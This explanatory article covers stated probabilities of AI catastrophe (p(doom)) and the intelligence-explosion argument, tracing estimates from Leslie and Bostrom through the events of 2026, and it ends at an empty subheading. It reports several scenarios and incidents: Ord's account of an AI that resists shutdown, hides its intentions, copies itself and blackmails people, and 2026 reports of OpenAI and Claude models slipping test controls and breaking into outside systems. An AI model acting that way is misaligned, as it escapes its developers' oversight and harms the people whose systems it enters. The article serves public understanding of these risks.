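# Stated probabilities of AI catastrophe (p(doom)) and the intelligence-explosion argument

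## What do "p(doom)" and "intelligence explosion" mean?

P(doom) is a person's own estimate of the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The "p" stands for probability, and what counts as "doom" depends on the speaker. The term began as shorthand on an online forum and spread to AI companies and newspapers. An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration in AI progress that would start once AI systems themselves do the work of improving AI. People often mention the two together, but someone can fear a slow catastrophe without an explosion, or expect an explosion that ends well.

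### The AI terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work. Researchers draw the line in different places, so they sometimes disagree about when AGI will arrive only because they define it differently. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano tied the estimates he published in 2023 to a demanding standard, AI "powerful enough to make human labor obsolete". Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, spoke more loosely in 2011 of "something like human level AI". *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a collection of quotations that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, includes both remarks.

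Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. A chess program that beats every human player is not a superintelligence, because it can only play chess. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), a short explainer for the general public, describes AGI as the forerunner of superintelligence. People disagree about how long the gap between the two would last.

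Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. A misaligned system does harm that nobody wanted, for instance by scoring well on its objective in a way that follows its instructions literally but defeats their purpose. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on the dangers of AI, distinguishes this from misuse, in which the system may work exactly as designed but a person uses it for something like building a biological weapon. Solving alignment would therefore prevent only some kinds of catastrophe.

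Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, and a slow one lasts years or more. These terms describe how long the transition takes, not when it starts, so a person can consistently believe that AGI is decades away and that takeoff will last only weeks.

An intelligence explosion is rapidly accelerating growth in AI capability, driven by AI improving AI. Each improvement has to make the next one come faster, so AI tools that only speed up researchers by a fixed amount do not qualify. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the popular form of the fear, that AI will improve AI faster than humans can understand or contain the process. Researchers also speak of a software intelligence explosion, driven by better algorithms alone, with the stock of computer chips held fixed. The distinction is useful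 because chip factories take years to build, while a developer can change an algorithm in an afternoon.

FOOM is a nickname for an intelligence explosion that is sudden and happens within one project or system. An explosion that took a couple of years and involved a dozen companies would not be a FOOM. Some writers use the terms interchangeably, which makes it hard to tell whether a critic of FOOM doubts the acceleration itself or only that a single system would leave the rest of the world behind.

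### Probability as a degree of belief

P(doom) is a subjective probability, a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how confident a particular person is that something will happen. Other probabilities are frequencies. An insurer who says that a certain kind of driver has a 5% chance of an accident in a given year has looked at many such drivers and found that about one in twenty had one. P(doom) can't be a frequency because there are no past cases of AI destroying or permanently subduing humanity to count.

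Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work helped found modern AI, gives a 10% to 20% chance of AI wiping out humanity in the coming decades. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 he defended the figure by saying that nobody would board a bus if told it had a 10% chance of crashing. A bus company could check such a figure against its records, but Hinton has no comparable records for AI catastrophe. He told CNN, in a remark that Axios quotes, that anybody who estimates probabilities of this sort is "really just making a wild guess". A guess can still be a person's honest degree of belief, and Hinton's stated purpose was to point to a serious risk, not to make a specific prediction.

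Philosophers' classic account of what such a number means uses betting, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) explains. For example, a ticket might pay £1 if it rains tomorrow and nothing if it stays dry. A person who would buy or sell that ticket for 10 pence has a degree of belief of 0.1, or 10%, in rain. This account has a problem when the event would make the prize worthless. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain bet that the world would end, but he would have had no use for the million pounds he stood to win. Some philosophers avoid this problem by asking only what price a person considers fair, whether or not anyone places the bet.

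Degrees of belief also have to be consistent with each other. Extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe, so a person who gives 15% to extinction and 10% to existential catastrophe is inconsistent, and someone could offer them a set of bets they would consider fair but that would lose them money whatever happened. The rules of probability also explain how to calculate new probabilities from old ones, but beyond consistency they put almost no limits on the starting probabilities, so two people can follow every rule and end up at 1% and 90%.

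### Four things to settle before comparing figures

A p(doom) means little unless the speaker specifies the outcome, the deadline, the conditions, and whether they have already adjusted the number for other people's opinions.

A person's p(doom) can depend heavily on which outcome they count as doom. Many people use "doom" to mean an existential catastrophe, which is either human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. Others mean only extinction. Some forecasting questions use a lower threshold, the death of at least a tenth of humanity, which would have few precedents but from which the survivors could recover. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic if it affects about 10% of the world's population, even if those people survive, and reserve "existential" for harm from which humanity could never recover its full potential. In 2023, Christiano put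 the probability that most humans would die within ten years of building powerful AI at 20%, but the probability that humanity would have "somehow irreversibly messed up our future" in the same period at 46%.

People who define doom differently can easily misunderstand each other. A reader commenting on *Stop talking about p(doom)* (King, 2024) imagines a conversation between Alice, whose p(doom) is 90%, and Bob, whose p(doom) is 5%. Alice means disempowerment, in which people survive but lose control, while Bob means extinction. Both consider disempowerment very likely and neither worries much about extinction, so their forecasts nearly agree. They disagree about whether losing control is acceptable in exchange for AI, which can't be seen from their p(doom) figures.

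A p(doom) figure depends on its deadline because risk accumulates. A constant risk of 1% a year comes to a little under 10% over a decade and more than 50% between now and 2100, so a person who believes in that risk could truthfully state either figure. Some speakers name a calendar date, some count from the arrival of a certain kind of AI, and some name no deadline. King notes that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means the probability that AI ever kills everyone.

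People cite all of the following estimates as answers to the same question. Axios reported Evan Hubinger's estimate, and *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* collects the rest.

| Speaker | Figure | Outcome | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic (2026) | over 10% | human extinction | within the next decade |
| Paul Christiano (2023) | 20% | most humans die | 10 years after powerful AI |
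| Paul Christiano (2023) | 46% | humanity irreversibly spoils its future | 10 years after powerful AI |
| Victoria Krakovna, Google DeepMind (2023) | about 20% | her own death from AI | before 2100 |
| Shane Legg (2011) | "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | human extinction | a year after roughly human-level AI |
| Emad Mostaque, founder of Stability AI (2024) | 50% | highly capable AI wipes out humanity | none |

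Christiano's and Legg's rows also carry a condition, since the period each covers starts only if somebody builds the AI in question. Some conditions are stricter. On joining OpenAI's board in September 2026, Christiano wrote that if people build superintelligence "without more robust alignment", he expects humanity to lose control of it permanently. He was not saying how likely he thinks people are to build it that way. Conditions can also concern what governments and companies do. Partly for this reason, *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* objects to single figures and prefers several probabilities, each of which assumes a different response from society. With only a single figure, someone who thinks the world cannot prevent a catastrophe may give the same high number as someone who thinks it could but won't.

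Last, stated probabilities differ in whether the speaker has allowed for what other people think. In a 2024 question-and-answer session with METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, Hinton said that he actually puts the existential threat at more than 50%, but gives a figure of 10% to 20% after taking into account the opinions of everybody he knows, because others think the risk is smaller. Members of the effective altruism movement, who try to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good, call the first figure an independent impression and the second an all-things-considered belief. Gregory Lewis drew the same distinction between "credence by my lights" and "credence all things considered", where credence means degree of belief, according to *Independent impression*, an entry in the movement's online reference work.

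The all-things-considered figure is normally the better guide for deciding what to do, since other informed people may have noticed something the speaker missed. Independent impressions are more informative for finding out what a group of experts knows, because if ten researchers have each moved towards the others' numbers before answering, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Readers can be misled when they see only one of the two. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* prints Hinton's "more than 50 percent", with a note that he was giving his personal estimate, and leaves out the 10% to 20%. News reports often give only the 10% to 20%, and they differ over the outcome and the deadline as well. Constantin attaches the figure to extinction in the coming decades. The Axios article on the extinction debate also names extinction but gives no deadline, and the Axios explainer lists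 the figure simply as Hinton's p(doom), a term that, according to the explainer, different people use for different disasters.

### Conditional probability

A conditional probability is the probability of one event on the assumption that another has happened. Mathematicians write the probability of A given B as P(A | B) and define it by dividing the probability that both happen by the probability of B:

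P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

Multiplying both sides of the definition by P(B) gives a way to estimate the risk in steps. Suppose a person thinks there is a 50% chance that anyone builds superintelligence this century, and a 20% chance of catastrophe if someone does. The chance that both happen is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, or 10%. This person might give a p(doom) of 20% if they assume superintelligence is built, or 10% without that assumption, while holding the same view. The 10% covers only catastrophes that involve superintelligence. For a complete figure, the person has to add the chance that nobody builds it but less capable AI still contributes to a catastrophe, for example by helping a terrorist design an engineered pandemic.

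People with very different beliefs can have the same p(doom). One person may be certain that superintelligence is coming and think it has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. Another may think it has only a 20% chance of arriving, but a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe if it does. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 10% in both cases. News that superintelligence is close should alarm the second person far more, because the first already expected it.

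The same arithmetic applies to an intelligence explosion. A p(doom) is the chance of an explosion times the chance of catastrophe given one, plus the chance of no explosion times the chance of catastrophe without one. People seldom state these parts separately, so readers may not be able to tell how much of the total depends on expecting an explosion. Legg's deadline of one year after human-level AI, for example, makes most sense if AI could go from matching people to overpowering them within months. Other people expect gradual disempowerment, in which AI replaces people step by step in the economy, culture and government until they have lost control. A p(doom) based on that prospect would hardly fall if an explosion turned out to be impossible.

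## How did people come to state the odds of an AI catastrophe?

People wrote about an intelligence explosion decades before they began putting odds on an AI catastrophe. The British mathematician I. J. Good described one in 1965. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge drew on Good's account in a 1993 essay about the singularity, a hypothetical point at which technological progress becomes too fast to comprehend. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of research on AI and human survival, recounts that Vinge raised the possibility of the "physical extinction of the human race" if nobody could prevent or confine the singularity. The futurist Ray Kurzweil expected an equally dramatic change but was much more confident that people could control it. Vinge put no number on the danger. The first people to publish odds of human extinction were worried about many dangers,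 and an intelligence explosion played little part in their figures.

### Extinction from any cause, 1996 to 2008

The philosopher John Leslie (1996), in *The end is nigh*, put the chance that humanity would die out within 500 years at 40%. He had started with a "guesstimate" of about 5%, after considering dangers such as nuclear war, biological weapons, the loss of the ozone layer, runaway global warming and accidents in particle physics. He raised the figure because of the doomsday argument, which he credited to the cosmologist Brandon Carter.

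In Carter's argument, when a person lives is evidence about how long humanity will last. Because the population has grown so fast, roughly one in ten of all people ever born were alive when Leslie wrote. If humanity dies out soon, those people have a fairly ordinary place in history. If it survives at its present size for many more centuries, perhaps only one person in 10,000 will have lived when they did, a remarkable coincidence for them. Leslie reasoned that people should hesitate to think themselves so exceptional and therefore take early extinction more seriously.

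Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, Leslie's figures would raise his 5% to about 98%. The rule multiplies the old odds by a ratio that measures how much better one hypothesis predicts the evidence than the other. Leslie's 5% corresponds to odds of 1 to 19, and his figures give a ratio of 1/10 divided by 1/10,000, or 1,000, so the new odds would be 1,000 to 19. Leslie stopped at 40%, which corresponds to a ratio of only about 13, so he must have given the argument far less than its full weight.

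His book *The End of the World*, published the same year, gave a different figure. In a review for Times Higher Education, *Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996), the engineer Ronald Bracewell quoted Leslie as putting humanity's chance of surviving five centuries at perhaps 70%, which leaves a 30% risk. Bracewell complained that Leslie had discussed each danger at length but then merely told readers what he felt inclined to say, instead of combining the separate risks as an actuary would. Critics of p(doom) made much the same complaint decades later.

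Leslie thought computers posed a more pressing threat than nanotechnology, the engineering of microscopic machines, which he expected to stay harmless for two or three centuries. Computers already helped to control nuclear weapons and ran information systems that might fail disastrously. Some AI researchers also said it might be good if smarter and happier machines replaced humanity. But none of these dangers requires AI to improve itself, and Leslie gave no separate figure for AI.

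Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) defined existential risk, the category of disaster that most p(doom) figures now refer to. Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the chance of such a disaster below 25%, and added that the best estimate might be considerably higher. This figure covered every cause and had no explicit deadline. He described estimating the total directly, by assigning a probability to each way things could go wrong, or indirectly, from general clues such as the absence of any visible alien civilisation. He called the 25% figure his subjective opinion and didn't publish a calculation deriving it from either method.

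Bostrom also explained why a subjective opinion was worth having. Before the first atomic bomb test, some physicists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Scientists now know that it could not have. Bostrom still counted the test as an existential risk, because people have to act on what they know at the time, and nobody could then rule the disaster out.

Bostrom ranked a "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth among the ways humanity might suddenly go extinct, below the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that the world is a computer simulation that somebody might switch off. His example was a machine that is given a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a giant calculator to solve it. He described an intelligence explosion mainly for uploads, which are human minds copied into a computer. If one upload improved itself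 suddenly enough, it could become far more intelligent than everybody else. At the time, he also wanted superintelligence to arrive early because it could help people deal with other dangers, such as nanotechnology.

The best-known figure of the period came from the astronomer Martin Rees, whose 2003 book *Our Final Century* gave civilisation no better than even odds of lasting until 2100. The diplomat Crispin Tickell quoted the line in his review, *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, and replied that he had more faith in human ingenuity. Rees was writing about "our present civilisation", which could collapse without everyone dying, and he said in *Our Fragile Future*, an interview with Vision, that he was not predicting the end of the world. In an article about the book, he worried most about engineered viruses and how much destruction one embittered person might soon be able to cause.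 He did not mention superintelligent AI, so his 50% is not evidence about p(doom), although people soon cited it in arguments about doom in general.

In July 2008, participants at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks gave a separate probability for an AI catastrophe in an informal questionnaire passed round by the organisers. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reported the median, or middle, answers, all of which cover the period before 2100.

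| Cause | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 5% | 5% |
| Weapons made with molecular nanotechnology | 10% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 30% | 4% |
| The worst engineered pandemic | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 10% | 1% |
| The worst natural pandemic | 5% | 0.05% |
| Any cause | not asked | 19% |

For nearly every cause, participants thought a billion deaths much more likely than extinction. A nuclear war, for instance, would probably leave survivors. The two medians were the same only for AI, perhaps because participants thought an AI capable of killing a billion people would have no reason or need to stop there. That would fit a sudden takeover by a single powerful system, but the questionnaire had no question about how superintelligent AI might come about, so the results don't show how many participants expected an intelligence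 explosion. Sandberg and Bostrom advised caution in interpreting the results. They had left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and the participants were attending a conference on catastrophes, so they were likely to take such risks seriously.

Bostrom (2009) similarly cautioned that the published estimates might look alarming partly because of publication bias, since an author who thinks humanity is safe has little reason to write a book about it. He also recalled that popular books of the late 1960s and early 1970s had predicted mass starvation by the 1980s or 1990s.

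### A sceptic coins the term

The first known use of "p(doom)" is in a comment the programmer Tim Tyler posted on 25 May 2009 on LessWrong, a forum for people interested in reasoning well. He was responding to "This Failing Earth", an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had co-founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to study the dangers of advanced AI. Tyler wondered why people had "so consistently overestimated" p(doom). He suspected that some wanted to play the hero and others wanted attention, and gave Rees's 50% as an example of a figure that had made people listen. He pointed out that people had been predicting the end of the world for thousands of years and had always been wrong.

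He answered two objections. The first was that humanity has survived so far. He replied that this is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because nobody can observe a world that has already ended. The second was that earlier predictions of doom had failed. He replied that those predictions had no plausible way of coming true, whereas modern technology provides several.

Tyler was talking about doom from any cause, not about the intelligence explosion in particular, although Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had debated on a related blog in late 2008 whether AI would take off suddenly. The term "p(doom)" stayed within this small community for more than a decade, and Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* describes it as originally an inside joke.

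### The first figures for AI alone

In 2011 a LessWrong member emailed AI experts to find out how much academics knew and worried about the risks. *Interview series on risks from AI* contains his letter, which used mathematical notation to ask for conditional probabilities. This made the answers easier to interpret than most p(doom) figures people quote today.

One of the experts, Shane Legg of DeepMind, gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, as long as no great disaster interrupted progress. When the interviewer asked how likely "badly done AI" was to cause human extinction, Legg answered "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" for the year after human-level AI, and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. He still considered AI the greatest risk of the century, just ahead of an engineered disease.

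The interviewer also asked Legg about the chance of an intelligence explosion, in which a human-level AI would modify itself into something vastly superhuman within hours, days, or five years. Legg declined to give a number. He expected the human team that built the AI to first scale it up well beyond human level, after which it would probably start to improve itself. That process "could be very fast, could be impossible", because even a perfect algorithm might gain less and less from additional computing power. His wide range for extinction makes sense given this uncertainty, since he could hardly be precise about the year after human-level AI without knowing whether it would improve itself in a day or not at all.

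Legg also thought awareness of the problem was too low, but that raising it could backfire. He thought that by the time mainstream researchers began to worry, large companies or governments might be secretly panicking and racing each other.

Surveys of AI researchers followed from 2012 on, but for years the estimate that people outside the field were most likely to see came from one philosopher, Toby Ord. In *The Precipice* (2020), he put the chance of existential catastrophe from all causes over the next hundred years at one in six. Most of that risk came from AI that does not share human values, which he put at one in ten. He started from what he took to be the overall view of experts, that there was about a one in two chance that somebody would develop AI within the century that could outperform people at almost every task. His one in ten therefore implies about a one in five chance of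 catastrophe if such AI is developed. He warned that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, which gives a range of about 3% to 30% for AI.

The forum post *The best way so far to explain AI risk* reproduces the chapter in which Ord set out how the catastrophe might happen. A sufficiently intelligent AI trained to earn rewards would recognise that it can't earn any if someone switches it off, and would therefore resist. It would also try to gain resources and to hide its intentions until people could no longer stop it. In Ord's example, the system copies itself across thousands of insecure computers, takes over millions more, and pays or blackmails people to act for it. It might then take control of the world by using the stolen computing power to make itself far more intelligent. It could instead run billions of cooperating copies, invent new weapons, or manipulate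 the leaders of powerful countries.

An intelligence explosion was therefore one of several routes to the same outcome, and Ord's estimate did not depend on it alone. He also counted AI gradually taking control among the dangers. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* found AI safety researchers similarly divided about which route was most likely. Asked to assume that a catastrophe had occurred, they gave each of five scenarios, including war and deliberate misuse, a median probability between 10% and 12.5%. Ord admitted that the case for AI risk was more speculative than the case for any other major risk in his book. He thought it deserved attention anyway because a speculative case for a large risk can matter more than a solid case for a tiny one, such as an asteroid impact.

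### Yudkowsky's two posts of 2022

Ord argued that AI risk was worth working on because a modest chance of an enormous loss is worth reducing. In two LessWrong posts in 2022, Yudkowsky treated that loss as the expected outcome.

Yudkowsky published "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" on 1 April. The argument was serious, although the date allowed readers to take it as a joke. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, or even try very hard to. He proposed that people stop picturing success and work on improving the odds regardless, so that humanity would at least die with more dignity.

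He measured dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival. If p is the probability of survival, the odds are p / (1 − p), and each doubling of the odds earns one unit. Raising humanity's chances from one in a million to two in a million earns about as much dignity as raising them from one in a thousand to two in a thousand. On an ordinary scale, someone who believes survival is nearly hopeless has almost nothing to gain from any single project, but on the logarithmic scale that person still has a reason to keep working.

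"AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" followed in June and listed Yudkowsky's reasons for pessimism, several of which centered on speed. He pointed to DeepMind's AlphaZero, which had surpassed all human knowledge of Go within about a day of playing against itself, as a sign that AI would not pause at the human level. He expected fast gains in capability, and thought that when they came, many safety methods that worked on weaker systems would fail at the same time. He argued that developers would have to get alignment right the first time they ran a dangerously intelligent system, because a failure would leave nobody alive to try again. His estimate depended more on a sudden jump in capability than any of the earlier ones, although the AlphaZero example shows that he had in mind rapid learning as well as AI that redesigns itself.

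Paul Christiano wrote a long reply that month. He agreed that there was a substantial chance of AI taking over and that people were not on track to prevent it. But he expected AI to speed up research considerably before any system could suddenly overpower humanity, which would give people more warning and more help. In August, Holden Karnofsky of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy considered a scenario in which companies develop extremely powerful AI very soon. He wrote that even in this scenario he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%.

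By early 2023, members of the effective altruism movement were teaching each other how to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. Katja Grace, who runs surveys of AI researchers, gave a conference talk in the San Francisco Bay Area on how she thought about the question and made her own estimate. She later wrote in *Will AI end everything?* that the most common response came from people who now felt able to think about the question themselves instead of just deferring to others.

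### The public hears about p(doom), 2023

In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable language model available to the public. Many people who had never given AI much thought could now talk to a system that passed professional exams and wrote working computer code. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May to speak freely about AI's dangers, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who had shared computing's highest award with him, also began warning about them.

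Bengio told Australia's ABC News in July that he put the chance of a catastrophe at around 20%. Two of his inputs were a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade and a more than 50% chance that AI, or people using it, would then turn the technology against humanity on a large scale. Multiplying these gives more than 25%, so he presumably thought humanity would survive some of the attacks. Neither input requires an intelligence explosion, because human-level AI would be enough and the attacker could be a person.

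On 30 May 2023 a group of researchers and executives published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed it, according to The Texas Orator's *Our Final Invention?* (2024), including Bill Gates and the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement gives no probability and doesn't explain how AI would cause extinction, so people could sign it whether they expected an intelligence explosion or feared engineered viruses, and whether their p(doom) was 1% or 90%.

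Critics responded at once. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the history of technology suggests the greatest risks come from the people who control the technology. They also doubted that extinction risk lacked attention, since the British prime minister's office and a White House document on AI strategy had already mentioned it. The AI researcher Andrew Ng wrote in *Existential Risk?*, a piece in his newsletter, that he respected many of the signers but did not understand the fear, and wanted a conversation about realistic risks.

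In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argued that anyone who wants to ignore a danger has to show that it is sufficiently improbable, and that the worse the disaster, the more improbable it has to be. He therefore thought that asking whether a catastrophe is realistic was the wrong test, and he found that even well-qualified commentators on AI had overlooked this. By Price's rule, a sceptic who says only that extinction is unlikely has not said enough, because a 1% chance of losing everyone might still be far too high. If the sceptic gives even a rough number, readers can at least tell whether "unlikely" means one in ten or one in a billion.

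The term p(doom) reached a mass readership on 6 December 2023, when the *New York Times* published Kevin Roose's article "Silicon Valley Confronts a Grim New A.I. Metric". By then it was a common topic at dinners in the technology industry. Public officials were also giving estimates, including Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who said about 15%. The following year the Australian rock band King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard named its record label p(doom) Records.

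As the question spread, most people gave only a number, but a few explicitly linked theirs to an intelligence explosion. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, put the odds at 70% to 80% in an interview about a month-by-month model of an intelligence explosion in 2027.

### September 2026

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that people who build AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but that many of them softened their language when speaking to the press. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected his posts and the replies.

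Coxon's warning centred on the intelligence explosion. He told CNN the next day that current models scared him less than the prospect of people using AI to make AI more intelligent. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* quotes his prediction of systems that could "hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight, and acquire real power and resources". He gave no probability for any of this in those posts.

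The number came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic and had no plans to leave. He replied within hours that Coxon was right and that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Two days later his post had over 40 million views. Tom's Hardware compared his figure with the New York Jets' chances of reaching the American football playoffs. The comparison gives a reasonable sense of the figure's size, but bookmakers can base their odds on decades of football results, and there is no similar record for AI catastrophe.

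Hubinger's figure is higher than it may look because its deadline is short. He did not say in his post how quickly he expected AI to go from its current abilities to superintelligence. The deadline suggests he thought this could happen within ten years, but steady progress could also produce superintelligence in that time, so his number alone does not show that he expected an intelligence explosion.

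Other employees of AI companies publicly agreed with the warning, and some named self-improvement as the reason. Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, wrote that there was no workable scientific plan for the risks of AI that recursively improves itself, and that many of her colleagues felt the same way. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI did not know what probability to give literal extinction, but he called the pace of progress "frankly terrifying" and thought humanity would need luck to avoid all the ways AI could go badly. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, confirmed that many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone.

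Some readers suspected a marketing stunt, because saying that a product might end the world implies that it is powerful. Drake Thomas of Anthropic answered that he would give up all his shares in the company to raise the chance of survival by one percentage point. Zeteo's writers questioned why the researchers had taken so long to speak up, and whether Thomas and his colleagues would really give up their shares once Anthropic's planned stock market listing had made them worth a fortune. It is also hard to tell from colleagues' public agreement how many people in the companies disagree, because those who thought Coxon was wrong had less reason to post.

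Security experts saw a more familiar problem. Peter Hall (2026) reported in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that Coxon had spoken out partly because of a break-in that July. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models had got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Artem Dinaburg of the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits told Hall that such incidents had generally been security failures, which better security practices could address. He admitted that alignment looked much harder than his own work and declined to predict the future. Nidhi Aggarwal of the security company HackerOne was less reassuring, arguing that 10,000 AI agents working together would eventually find a way through defences designed against human attackers.

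Anthropic had changed its assessment of similar events. In July it disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real systems three times during tests that staff had mistakenly left connected to the internet, and it blamed mostly operational errors. After finding a fourth case in September, it put more emphasis on the models' biased reasoning and recklessness. These incidents are evidence that AI can act against its developers' wishes, but not that it can rapidly improve itself. Acting against developers' wishes matters for p(doom) whether or not an intelligence explosion follows. Axios noted at the time that existing systems could not make humanity lose control, according to that year's International AI Safety Report.

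### Mathematicians take up the question

Jacob Tsimerman received a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in the summer of 2026 and immediately announced that he was giving up mathematical research to work on AI safety. He saw little future for the kind of mathematics he enjoyed and was very worried that AI could kill everyone. In early September he announced the Mathematical AI Safety Institute and asked Timothy Gowers, an earlier Fields medallist, to join its scientific advisory panel.

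Gowers accepted because he did not know how worried he ought to be. *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026) describes his attempt to find out. He had long been more anxious about climate change, and part of him had avoided the subject of AI for fear of what he would have to do if the arguments convinced him. If he came to believe there was a 30% chance of extinction within five years, he wondered how he could face his one-year-old grandson without making a serious effort to reduce it. He said that such a belief was not extreme in some circles.

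Tsimerman did not give a p(doom) when he set out his aims, but he used probabilities to explain why the work could be worthwhile even for someone who is unsure. If mathematicians could lower the chance of extinction by only 0.1 percentage points, they would save 0.001 times the world's population in expectation, or over eight million lives. The calculation requires no view about how AI would cause extinction, but it assumes that mathematicians can make that much difference. Tsimerman thought that an international treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more.

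Gowers compared the debate to a series of layers. The bottom layer is the objections people think of when they first hear about the risk, the next is the standard replies, and so on upwards. He admitted that until recently all his own objections had come from the bottom layer. In January 2025 he had recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky, in which he argued that an AI would have to want things before it could want to kill anyone, and that it was not clear it would want anything. Nobody released the recording. Gowers suspected his arguments had been too elementary to interest Yudkowsky, though there had also been problems with the sound.

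More people gave figures that autumn. In October, Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI, DeepMind and the British government's AI safety institute, put the odds at 50% if someone creates superintelligence. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave a range of 5% to 50%, depending on the definition of doom.

### From researchers to governments

The officials who mentioned extinction in 2023 were mostly repeating a general concern. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned about self-improvement in particular. In remarks published by the UK Prime Minister's Office as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he said that the world might be close to a tipping point at which AI starts to improve itself without human direction, and called on countries to agree that people must always stay in control.

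Burnham planned to use Britain's presidency of the G20 to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. Countries that joined would commit to human oversight of AI, independent checks, and disclosure of risks and accidents. He also set up and chaired a Cabinet committee on AI. A parliamentary committee had asked in September for a law specifically on AI, but Burnham indicated that he wanted to settle the international principles first, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

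## Why might AI that improves AI lead to a sudden jump in capability?

I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. He added that people would never need to invent anything again, as long as the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He thought human survival depended on building such a machine early.

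His premise about design is true by definition, since a machine that beats everyone at everything intellectual must beat them at designing machines. The next step is weaker, because a machine could design better than any person and still fail to design anything better than itself. Even if it succeeded, the gains might shrink. Suppose the first machine builds one that is 10% more capable, the next adds 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on. Even if this continued forever, no machine would be more than about 21% more capable than the first.

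In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers supplied the missing premise, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He called this the proportionality thesis. If every generation is 10% better than the last, fifty generations multiply capability by more than 100. Chalmers gave the example of Alan Turing, who he said was only modestly more intelligent than an average person but could design a computer, while the average person could design nothing important. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the early days of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing intelligent systems.

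Good's argument assumes a machine that surpasses people at everything, which is more than it needs. Natural selection produced human brains even though it can't plan ahead or write a scientific paper. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, concluded that an AI could start an explosion if it were excellent at computer science but still bad at, say, charming people. He guessed that the starting point lay somewhere between an improved version of existing software for optimising programs and a very fast copy of the mathematician John von Neumann.

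Good's phrase has since come to cover three claims that can be true or false separately. The first is that progress accelerates, because each improvement to AI helps to produce the next. The second is that the change is abrupt, so that AI goes from modest influence to overwhelming power with little in between. The third is that all this happens within one project, which leaves the rest of the world behind. FOOM combines all three. But progress could accelerate over a decade and give people plenty of warning, or a hundred companies could make the same abrupt jump together because they use the same published method. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), for example, argues that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a few years, which requires acceleration but doesn't require one project to leave the others behind.

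### When would improvement sustain itself?

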